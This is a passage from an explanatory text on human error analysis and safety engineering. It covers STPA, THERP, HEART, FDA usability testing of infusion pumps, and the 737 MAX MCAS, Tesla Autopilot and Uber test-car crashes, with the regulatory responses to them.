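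For every plausible error, the analyst then looks for a later step where the person could notice it. Suppose a nurse programming an infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, types 52 instead of 5.2. If the next screen shows the dose for the patient's weight, the nurse may notice the error there. If no later step would reveal the error, the designers know where to add one.

SHERPA makes it harder to forget a type of error, but it follows the task as the designers imagine it. *STPA*, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the harm instead. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it to find accidents that can happen when every component works as specified. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. They then consider four ways in which a command can be dangerous:

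- nobody gives it when the system needs it
- someone or something gives it when it causes harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

The Warsaw landing shows why this list is useful. An analysis of pilot error might lead designers only to lock the reversers in flight. With STPA, they would also consider what happens if reverse thrust is missing on a short, wet runway, and look for reasons the lock might stay on, such as a landing with little weight on one leg. The same four entries apply to pilots and to software, so the analysis covers failures by both. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reports that safety analysts have traditionally counted the human operator only as a protection against hazards, although people fail too.

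Some engineers are adapting this kind of search to AI systems. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) map every point at which a person and an AI system exchange information, check each exchange against a list of possible failures, and trace the causes and effects. In their invented example, an AI model recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If small changes in the data keep altering the recommendation, or the controller can't understand it in time, the controller may learn to ignore the system or may follow it without understanding. These two responses need different remedies, and checking only the model's accuracy would reveal neither. The example can't show whether the method finds more problems than SHERPA or STPA would.

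### Numerical error rates

None of these methods requires analysts to estimate how often people will make an error. Nuclear engineers often want that estimate because they calculate the risk of a whole plant. If they left out the operators, they would in effect be assuming that operators never make errors.

In 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that set out *THERP*, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst divides a task into steps, looks up a basic error rate for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst then combines the steps in a branching diagram that includes chances to recover from errors.

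*HEART*, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. The analyst chooses the most similar of a few general types of task, each with a basic error rate, and then adjusts the rate for each unfavourable condition:

error rate = basic rate × [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1]

The multiplier is the condition's largest possible effect, and the share is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of that effect applies. For a completely familiar, well-designed routine task, the basic error rate is 0.0004. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors has a multiplier of 11. If the analyst sets the share at 0.4, the adjustment is ((11 − 1) × 0.4) + 1 = 5, and the error rate becomes 0.0004 × 5 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

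Another analyst could reasonably classify the same task differently. Typing a dose into a pump might count in HEART as a completely familiar routine task, or as a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill. The basic error rate for the second category is 0.02, which is 50 times the rate for the first. For 100,000 entries, one analyst would predict 40 errors and the other 2,000, before either had made any adjustment.

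In a study published in 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested the methods by asking 30 assessors to estimate 30 error rates already known from real data, using THERP, HEART or a third method. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. Supporters can fairly say that this is accurate enough to separate very risky steps from trivial ones, but the range is wide. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, any estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 is within a factor of ten, and more than a quarter of the estimates fell outside that range.

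Aviation and medical regulators are sceptical of such numbers. GAMA tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict how often crews will make an error, and it cites US guidance that allows a numerical approach only if the manufacturer can show that it is valid. US medical guidance likewise treats the severity of the possible harm as more useful than its probability. Ignoring probability means that a weekly error and a once-in-a-century error get the same treatment if both could kill, but this is acceptable when the estimates are so uncertain. Numbers are more useful for comparing two designs, particularly if the same design is better even when the error rate is much higher or lower. Numbers from a system's own records are also better than those from a general table.

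### Two safeguards on an infusion pump

The figures in this example are invented. Nurses at a group of hospitals make 100,000 entries on infusion pumps and make a slip in 1 of every 1,000, or 100 in total. A dose limit in the pump's software catches 90% of these slips. A second nurse then checks each entry.

| Safeguards | Slips that reach a patient |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Dose limit only | 10 |
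| Second checker only, catching 90% | 10 |
| Both, with the checker still catching 90% | 1 |
| Both, with a checker who trusts the software and catches 30% | 7 |

A designer can multiply the two failure rates (0.1 × 0.1) only if the checker works as well with the software as without it. In that case, one slip in a hundred gets through. If automation bias reduces the checker's success rate to 30%, seven get through. Adding the software still helps, since the checker alone would have let ten through, but most of the expected benefit is lost.

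The hospitals would also be more exposed if the software failed. Suppose someone installs a pump without its list of dose limits. Checkers who had never relied on the software would miss 10 of every 100 slips, but those who had come to depend on it would miss 70, unless they knew the list was missing.

Trust aside, a checker who is just as careful as before might still do worse, because the slips that get past the limit are harder to spot. The limit catches slips that produce an extreme dose, such as 52 instead of 5.2. Those it misses, such as 2.5 instead of 5.2, look more plausible to a person too.

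THERP adjusts for safeguards that tend to fail together. If a checker working independently would miss a proportion N of slips, THERP raises this to (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 for moderate dependence and (1 + N) ÷ 2 for high dependence. With N = 0.1, the checker misses 23% or 55% of slips, so about two or six of the ten remaining slips reach patients. The formulas are conventions, and the checker who misses 70% is worse than either predicts, but using them is better than assuming independence without evidence.

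False alarms can also weaken the first safeguard. If the limit also rejects 1% of correct entries, it produces 999 false alarms along with its 90 true ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Nurses would soon learn to expect false alarms. If the pump lets them override the limit and they do so for one true alarm in five, the limit stops only 72 slips. A checker who catches 30% of the remaining 28 would let about 20 through, twice as many as an independent checker would let through without the software.

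### Testing with users

The difference between one slip and seven depends on how a checker behaves, so the designers have to watch people use the pump. The main US reference for such tests is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Its recommendations aren't binding, but manufacturers follow them because FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale. FDA revised the text in August 2026 without changing its main expectations for testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

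In the final test, people who represent the intended users carry out every *critical task*, meaning one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. They use the finished design, with the same instructions and training as real users. The manufacturer's employees can't normally take part. Participants shouldn't think aloud as they work, because people don't do this in real use. The test should take place between an hour and several days after training, so that participants have a chance to forget.

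Test conditions need to be as demanding as those in real use. FDA mentions dim lighting, distractions, several tasks at once and multiple alarms. A nurse who can easily identify one alarm in a quiet room may not know which machine to attend to first when three alarms sound at once. A test with a single, genuine alarm would not reveal the problem in FDA's hypothetical example, in which a user ignores a genuine overheating warning after repeated false alarms.

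Observers should record close calls, where a participant makes an error but recovers in time, as well as errors that would have caused harm. They interview participants only after the tasks, because people may not know they have made an error. In another of the FDA's examples, users enter patients' weights in pounds without realising that the device records only kilograms. Other participants can complete a task correctly and then explain that a screen nearly misled them.

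A manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new test for every change to a device. In a July 2026 presentation of FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials compared two changes to an implanted infusion pump. A larger drug reservoir didn't change the doctor's programming tasks, so a written explanation was enough. Replacing the programmer's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen and new menus affected critical tasks on a device with a history of use errors, so FDA would expect a new test.

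Choosing representative users is harder in aviation, where the people easiest to recruit are often the manufacturer's own test pilots. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) ranks pilots from airlines and other operators first and development test pilots last for certification tests. It roughly reverses this order for early design, when technical knowledge matters more. GAMA recommends including both pilots with close to the minimum flying hours and pilots with more than 3,000, since the two groups may make different errors. A test pilot who helped develop the design or the test shouldn't take part as a subject. Training before the test shouldn't emphasize the failure the crew will face, or they will expect it.

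### Small samples and unusual behaviour

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients needs at least 30. It cites a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use one piece of software and then drew repeated samples from them. On average, samples of five people found 86% of the known problems, but the worst sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average, and every one found at least 90%. These percentages cover only the problems Faulkner knew about, so they leave out any that none of the 60 people encountered.

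The chance that 15 people will reveal an error depends on how common it is. If a share p of users make the error, the probability that at least one of n people will make it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for failure-free trials.

| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 people | Chance of seeing it with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 67% |
| 10% | 79% | 41% |
| 5% | 54% | 23% |
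| 1% | 14% | 5% |

The last column is relevant to aviation, where GAMA recommends testing with three to five crews, and more for designs that are especially new or complex. Such a test can find a display that confuses many pilots, but it will probably miss an error that only one crew in 20 would make. Even if none of 15 people make an error, the share of users who would make it could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

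The FDA uses usability tests to find the causes of errors rather than to measure how often they occur. If three of 15 people try to flush a pump's tubing while it is still connected to the patient, the designers should find out what misled them, which matters much more than whether the true error rate is 10% or 30%.

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. FDA warns that participants may be unrealistically careful, which makes the design look safer than it is. They may also be less careful than usual. In one FDA example, a participant doesn't check a component's expiry date because they don't expect a test to include expired components. FDA calls this a *test artifact* and doesn't require a redesign for it. Manufacturers have a motive to explain away errors like this, but FDA says that many such explanations may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating.

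### Planted faults

When slips are rare, the designers can test the second checker by planting wrong entries in a simulation and counting how many the checker catches. They can't learn much by waiting for real slips. If 15 nurses make ten pump entries each and the slip rate is 1 in 1,000, there is only a 14% chance that the test will include even one slip.

Suppose each of the 15 nurses checks several entries, including two planted slips that the dose limit has missed. If they catch 9 of the 30 slips, their success rate is 30%, with a plausible range of about 15% to 49%. That range is wide, and it would be wider if some nurses were much better than others. But it is far below the 90% that the designers had hoped for, so they would still learn that the nurses catch too few slips.

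Airport security has long planted faults in real work. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software tells screeners when a threat they reported was artificial and when they have missed one. Supervisors can measure detection during ordinary shifts, when screeners are tired, busy and unaware of which bag is a test.

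The planted images may also keep screeners more alert. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. If no images were planted, a screener might work for years without seeing a bomb.

The 30% measured in the pump test may therefore be too high. Planted slips are much more common than real ones, so the nurses will probably catch a larger share of slips in the test than they would on the ward. Designers can reduce this effect by planting fewer slips among more entries, although the test then takes longer.

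Planted faults have to look real, or people will learn to recognise them and their scores will be a poor measure of how well they catch genuine ones. People must also respond to every fault as if it were real, because a screener who assumes that a gun is another test may let it through. On a hospital ward, a planted wrong dose could reach a patient if the checker missed it, so this kind of test should be run in a simulator unless another reliable barrier would stop the dose.

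Repeated tests can affect the participants too. GAMA warns that airline pilots who face one demanding failure after another in a simulator may become tired or lose confidence. They may also learn a response that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly.

### Choosing a remedy

When a test reveals a dangerous error, designers can choose among several remedies. FDA follows the international risk management standard ISO 14971, which puts changes to the design first, protective measures second, and instructions and training last. The table applies this order to medical equipment and divides the protective measures more finely. Each remedy generally depends more on the user than the one above it.

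| Remedy | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Connectors that fit only the correct port | Other equipment may need to change |
| Limit | A pump that refuses doses above a maximum | It accepts a wrong dose below the maximum |
| Undo | A button that restores the previous settings | It can't take back a drug already given |
| Delay | A pump that waits ten seconds before starting | It costs time in an emergency |
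| Warning | A message about an unusual dose | People ignore warnings that are often false |
| Training | A lesson on entering decimal points | People forget, and trained people still make slips |

In one of FDA's examples, a user attaches fresh and used dialysis fluid to the wrong ports because all the connectors are identical. New labels might reduce the error, but the manufacturer would have to test whether they did. A different connector for each port would make the wrong connection impossible, and in this example the manufacturer would not have to test that change further.

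Undo and delay work well together. A nurse can't undo a dose that has entered the bloodstream, but can cancel one that the pump hasn't started. A short delay before the pump starts therefore gives the nurse time to correct an otherwise irreversible error. The delay helps only if something draws attention to the error during that time, such as a large display of the dose and the patient's weight.

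Any safeguard against an accidental action can also obstruct that action when the crew needs it, as the Warsaw crew discovered. US aviation guidance, which GAMA quotes, gives the example of shutting down an engine. Designers could add enough guards and locks to make an accidental shutdown very unlikely, but the crew might then be unable to shut the engine down quickly enough in a fire. The guidance therefore requires protection only "to the extent practicable", taking account of cost as well as the crew's need to act.

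FDA's highest category also includes automating tasks that people often get wrong. Bainbridge's work gives a reason for caution. A pump that reads the prescription electronically would remove typing slips, but the nurse would then have to notice the rare prescription that the pump misreads, and would have less practice at working out doses. The designers should analyse this new task before they treat typing slips as solved.

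Warnings and training come last because they leave the hazard in place and rely on people to avoid it every time. Knowledge fades after training, and a manual may be out of reach when someone needs it. Training also does little to prevent slips, though it is more useful for mistakes that come from missing knowledge, such as not knowing how to leave the 737's approach mode.

People sometimes skip a safety step even when they know they should follow it. FDA describes participants who read the warning to disinfect a finger before a blood test, understood the risk of infection and skipped the step because "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept the remaining risk in that case because further changes to the meter were unlikely to help and its benefits outweighed the danger. If a manufacturer responds to dangerous errors in a test by promising more training, however, FDA requires new test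 data showing that the training works.

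## The Boeing 737 MAX and partly automated cars

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react if an automatic function on its new 737 MAX pushed the nose down when it shouldn't. The simulation left out most of the alarms that a real fault would set off. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the 737 it was based on. At a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines and their housings tend to lift the nose. US rules require the control column to become harder to pull as this angle rises. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down.

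The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined how Boeing had won approval for the function. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic:

1. MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack measured by either of two sensors passed a threshold.
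2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. In the two crashes, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The fourth step makes sense if the angle really is high. But a broken sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does, so the cycle could continue for the rest of the flight.

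False activations were also likely to make up a large share of the total. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, explains in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that a MAX in normal flight should never reach an angle at which MCAS operates. As an example with invented rates, suppose a genuine high angle occurs on 1 flight in 10 million and a sensor fault on 1 in a million. Ten of every 11 activations would then be false. When the real condition is very rare, most activations can be false even if the sensor is reliable.

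### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This rating depended on its assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls and trim away the extra force on the column at once. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure that ends with using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor.

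According to the NTSB, Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. Boeing also checked them with pilots in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots tried the fault again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating.

The engineers simulated the movement without simulating anything that might cause it. On the real aircraft, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also corrupts other readings, so the pilots in the crashes had more to deal with:

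| What the pilots would notice | Boeing's test | The two crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The nose drops and the column gets heavier | Yes | Yes |
| The column shakes to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| The two airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| The two altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

The first row suggests a runaway stabiliser, while the others suggest a stall or unreliable instruments, which have their own procedures. Boeing had tested whether pilots could carry out the right response once the problem was fairly obvious, but the crews would first have to work out which problem they had.

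### Three flights with the same fault

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's column began to shake as the nose lifted. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down, and they trimmed it up again. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

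The captain had called for the unreliable airspeed checklist. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the FAA, recounts that the first officer couldn't remember the steps and had trouble finding the page. The captain had also asked the first officer to handle the radio, and the two ran out of time before finishing the checklist. Neither pilot had received training on MCAS.

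On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa and read 59 degrees higher than the right. After MCAS had moved the trim twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as Boeing expected crews to do. But the nose was still trimmed too far down, and the switches that stopped MCAS also disconnected the electric trim that could have corrected it, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the data recorder registered two short electric trim movements, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

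Like the reverser lock at Warsaw, the cutout switches blocked a useful action along with a harmful one.

A different crew had survived the fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew flew to their destination with manual trim. Recovery was therefore possible, but the crew had countered several automatic trim movements before using the switches, and the NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. These three flights are enough to reject the claim that pilots would readily cope, though too few to estimate how often they would.

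### Separating the two problems

MCAS had a competence gap because it couldn't distinguish a high angle of attack from a broken sensor. The new software that the FAA required in 2020 compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. The readings had differed by about four times that threshold on the Lion Air flights and almost 11 times that threshold on the Ethiopian one.

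The design also made no allowance for pilots who responded slowly or were confused, because each new activation could add to the last. The new software activates only once for each high-angle event and limits the movement, so pilots can always control the nose with the column alone. This gives a crew that misdiagnoses the fault time to reconsider. These limits would have helped even if the sensor comparison had failed.

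Some commenters on the redesign, including families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, objected that MCAS would now switch itself off after a single sensor failure. They argued that if the rules require the function, it should have a backup. The FAA replied that an aircraft must be able to fly and land safely after any single failure, and that the MAX can do so without MCAS. A function must keep working after a fault if the aircraft can't fly without it, but one that is seldom needed, like MCAS, can safely switch itself off. The FAA's argument is sound if its tests of the aircraft without MCAS were sound, and it reports that analysis, simulation and flight tests all supported its conclusion.

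### Seven recommendations

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to reconsider MAX safety assessments that assume immediate, correct action by pilots, taking account of every alert they might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other large US-certified aircraft.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation.
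4. Develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into regulations and guidance.
6. Develop design standards for tools that show a crew which failure to deal with first.
7. Require such tools on large aircraft.

The FAA has made the clearest progress on the first recommendation. It required new software and ran an evaluation with Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators in September 2020, using airline pilots with varied experience. The regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed special training in a full simulator. The NTSB said the FAA's proposal showed "positive progress" on this recommendation.

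Work on methods has been slower. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) found still no guidance on validating assumptions about crews in these assessments. In December 2022, the FAA had published a draft revision of its general guidance on safety assessment, and Congress had ordered an expert review of assumptions about pilots' response times, including when several alerts conflict. GAMA released a voluntary method for analysing crew errors in 2024.

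Congress has done more than the FAA to bring in better alerts. US law now bars the FAA from certifying a new large aircraft without a modern alerting system if the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that lawmakers let two further versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, keep their older alerting systems. In return, every MAX must eventually have two improvements that Boeing was adding to the 737-10.

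The first makes the automation more competent by adding a third source of angle-of-attack data, which the FAA calls "synthetic". When two sources disagree, a third can indicate which one is wrong. The second makes the crew's task less demanding by providing a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, so they wouldn't have to diagnose a fault while the column shook throughout the flight.

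FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) ties the deadlines to the certification of the 737-10, which Boeing (2026) announced on 20 October 2026. New MAX aircraft will need both improvements from October 2027, and airlines can't fly older ones without them after October 2029, almost 11 years after the first crash. Neither requirement covers most other airliners already in service, so Congress has only partly met the last two recommendations.

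### When crews cope

Evidence from beyond the crashes gives a mixed picture of how well pilots handle failures in modern aircraft. *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, a 2025 MIT thesis by Perez Gago, analysed official investigation reports from around the world for 2000 to 2024. Crews of newer generations of aircraft responded appropriately in a higher percentage of cases. Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures had improved compared with a study of 1990 to 2000, but responses to failures of instruments and navigation, and of automatic flight systems, were still poor.

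Pilots responded better to hydraulic and electrical failures when a crew alerting system displayed messages about them, but the messages made little difference for failures involving instruments, fuel or automatic flight. Perez Gago suggests that this is because those failures are more complex. A pilot who reads that a pump has failed knows most of what matters, while one who reads that two airspeed readings disagree still has to work out which is wrong and what other systems are using it. More alerts alone would therefore have been a weak remedy for the MAX, where an automatic flight function was using data from a failed instrument.

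Investigators mostly write reports about serious events, so these percentages don't show how often crews cope with failures in general. Chandra and colleagues also looked at 20 reports that pilots sent to NASA's confidential reporting system. Crews had trouble diagnosing the fault in about half of the reports. Nearly all couldn't fix it in flight, and most diverted or turned back. So a pilot can be a good safeguard without understanding the fault, if the aircraft stays controllable and there is somewhere to land.

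They compared the MAX crashes with three emergencies in which everyone survived:

- *Qantas 72, 2008.* False angle-of-attack data and a flaw in the flight control software made an Airbus A330 drop suddenly, twice. The captain never found the cause, but saw that his display disagreed with the first officer's, used the other instruments and flew by hand to an airport.
- *US Airways 1549, 2009.* The crew that landed on the Hudson had less than four minutes. Their checklist assumed a much higher altitude and they couldn't finish it, but they knew at once that both engines had failed.
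- *Qantas 32, 2010.* An engine failure on an Airbus A380 damaged many other systems. Five pilots were on board, and they spent 50 minutes working through messages before they landed safely.

Each crew had an advantage the MAX crews lacked. Qantas 72 was cruising in calm weather, the US Airways crew had an obvious diagnosis, and the Qantas 32 crew had time and extra help. Their captains were also more experienced. The FAA chose these five accidents, and experience, time pressure and the type of fault all varied together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Chandra and colleagues call their observations somewhat speculative.

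### Tesla's Autopilot

A MAX pilot had to recover the aircraft when a function activated that should have stayed off, whereas the driver of a partly automated car has to notice when a function that usually works well has reached its limit. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines cruise control with automatic steering called Autosteer.

In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, drove at 74 mph into the side of a lorry crossing the highway. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died. Tesla's manual recommended Autosteer for limited-access highways, where traffic doesn't cross, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. The NTSB found that in 37 minutes of Autopilot use, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

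Autopilot's competence gap was that it could not reliably detect crossing traffic. Tesla could have closed this gap by using the car's maps and position to restrict Autosteer to suitable roads. The system also failed to tolerate human error because its check on the driver's attention was weak. A sensor in the steering column detected whether the driver was applying a slight turning force, which a driver can do while looking at a phone. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is a better check, though a driver can look at the road without taking it in.

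In 2017, the NTSB recommended both kinds of change to Tesla and other manufacturers. In March 2019, another Tesla driver using Autopilot died when the car hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway at Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told the investigators that limits on an operational design domain didn't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. That argument holds only if the driver knows the system's limits better than the car does and respects them.

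The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
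| The car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one | 145 | 31% |
| The car left the road after the driver switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 | 24% |

In the first group, the car did not respond to the obstacle and the driver did not compensate, so either a better detector or a better attention check might have helped. The second group is mainly a mismatch between the system and its environment, which a lower speed or a restriction in bad weather could address. The third looks like mode error. Nudging the wheel can turn off the automated steering while the cruise control keeps the car moving, and the driver may not realise that nobody is steering. A clearer signal would help, but an eye-tracking camera might not.

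NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among manufacturers because it combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system they could use very freely. The recall of December 2023 added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, but it didn't confine the feature to those highways. When NHTSA began to review the recall, it noted that crashes had continued in updated cars. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which made it a weaker safeguard against inattention.

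Restricting a system to certain roads helps only if it can handle what happens on them. Ford's BlueCruise works hands-free only on approved highways and uses a camera to monitor the driver. Yet NHTSA investigated two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, killing three people. One reason was that the system's cruise control was designed not to respond to some stationary objects at high speed, in order to avoid false alarms.

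### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB reconstructed what the software had done.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away. With half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. The sensors therefore detected her well before the car had to brake, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the category changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians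 crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator a chance to act. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman.

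Uber therefore relied on the operator in the emergencies that its software was slow to handle, but gave that person almost no warning. Drivers in simulators take several times longer than 0.2 seconds even to make a first movement. Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one and disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

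Keeping a pedestrian's earlier positions when the system reclassified her would have addressed the competence gap. Leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would have protected against the operator's lapse, because it worked without the operator. Uber made both changes after the crash. It also removed the one-second delay and added a second person and live attention monitoring to its test cars.

### Investigations and rulings since 2025

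In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through the end of a road at Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her companion. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

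In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The case concerned drivers' expectations rather than a particular crash. Tesla changed its marketing, and in February 2026 the department dropped its threat to suspend the company's sales licence. A more accurate name may help drivers who misunderstand the system, but not those who knowingly misuse it.

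NHTSA is now investigating Full Self-Driving, which also handles city streets but still requires supervision. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights. In March 2026, it upgraded another investigation, into crashes in glare, fog and dust. One issue is whether the system detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time. The tests of runway monitors showed how hard such detection can be.

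### Were the pilots and drivers to blame?

Critics of this emphasis on design can point to serious failings by the people involved. Chandra and colleagues report that both Lion Air pilots had negative remarks on their training records, and that the Ethiopian crew omitted several actions their training called for. The Ethiopian crew also tried four times to engage the autopilot. After the first crash, the FAA had told operators how to recognise the fault and to leave the cutout switches off. Ethiopian investigators thought these instructions were unclear, but the NTSB thought they were clear and the crew hadn't followed them.

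When the NTSB announced its recommendations, it pointed out that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which was the task of the Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities. Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that Indonesia's final report repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 more, addressed to seven organisations including the airline.

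The car cases are less ambiguous. The Uber operator was paid to watch the road, and the NTSB named the failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The Key Largo driver accepted that he was at fault.

These people did bear responsibility, but that doesn't reduce the designers' share as neatly as the jury's percentages suggest. A court has to divide the damages, whereas an engineer has to ask which change would make the next death less likely, and two changes can each be enough to prevent the same crash. A more conscientious operator would have helped in the Uber car that night, but choosing such operators would have done less for a test programme with many people on long, uneventful shifts, because attention fades even in people who are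 trying.

The critics' best point is that this reasoning needs a limit. If designers must allow for every failing, drivers have little reason to pay attention and nobody could build anything. Aviation rules set a limit by excluding malice and recklessness. On the MAX, the expected errors were slow diagnosis and poor prioritisation when many alarms went off at once, which are well within that limit. Looking at a phone while driving is closer to recklessness, but it is so common, and Autopilot makes it so tempting, that a car maker can't treat it as a surprise.

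### Could anyone have known beforehand?

After any accident, an analyst can find a demand that exceeded somebody's competence and an error that the design didn't catch. If no crash could count against the framework, fitting these cases into it proves nothing. For example, *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, a NASA study, found an alerting failure in all 28 safety events it examined. But without a matching set of uneventful flights, such a result can't show how many aircraft with similar weaknesses never had an accident.

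A fairer test uses only what people knew before each crash. For the MAX, the NTSB cites a 1996 warning from an FAA team that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews to find the primary failure. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry called for aircraft that tolerate incorrect responses to malfunctions, and found the methods for assessing such responses unsatisfactory. Investigators of the 2009 Air France 447 crash concluded that a succession of messages had kept the crew from diagnosing blocked speed sensors. On Qantas 72, false angle-of-attack data had already caused flight software to push an airliner's nose down.

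These general warnings did not predict MCAS, and they also applied to many aircraft that have flown safely. But they were specific enough to suggest failing one sensor in the simulator and letting every resulting alert go off. This check would have been inexpensive because Boeing's engineers already had the simulator and the pilots. The result might not have been conclusive, since a few test pilots who expect a fault may cope better than an airline crew, but it would have shown the engineers what the crew would see and hear.

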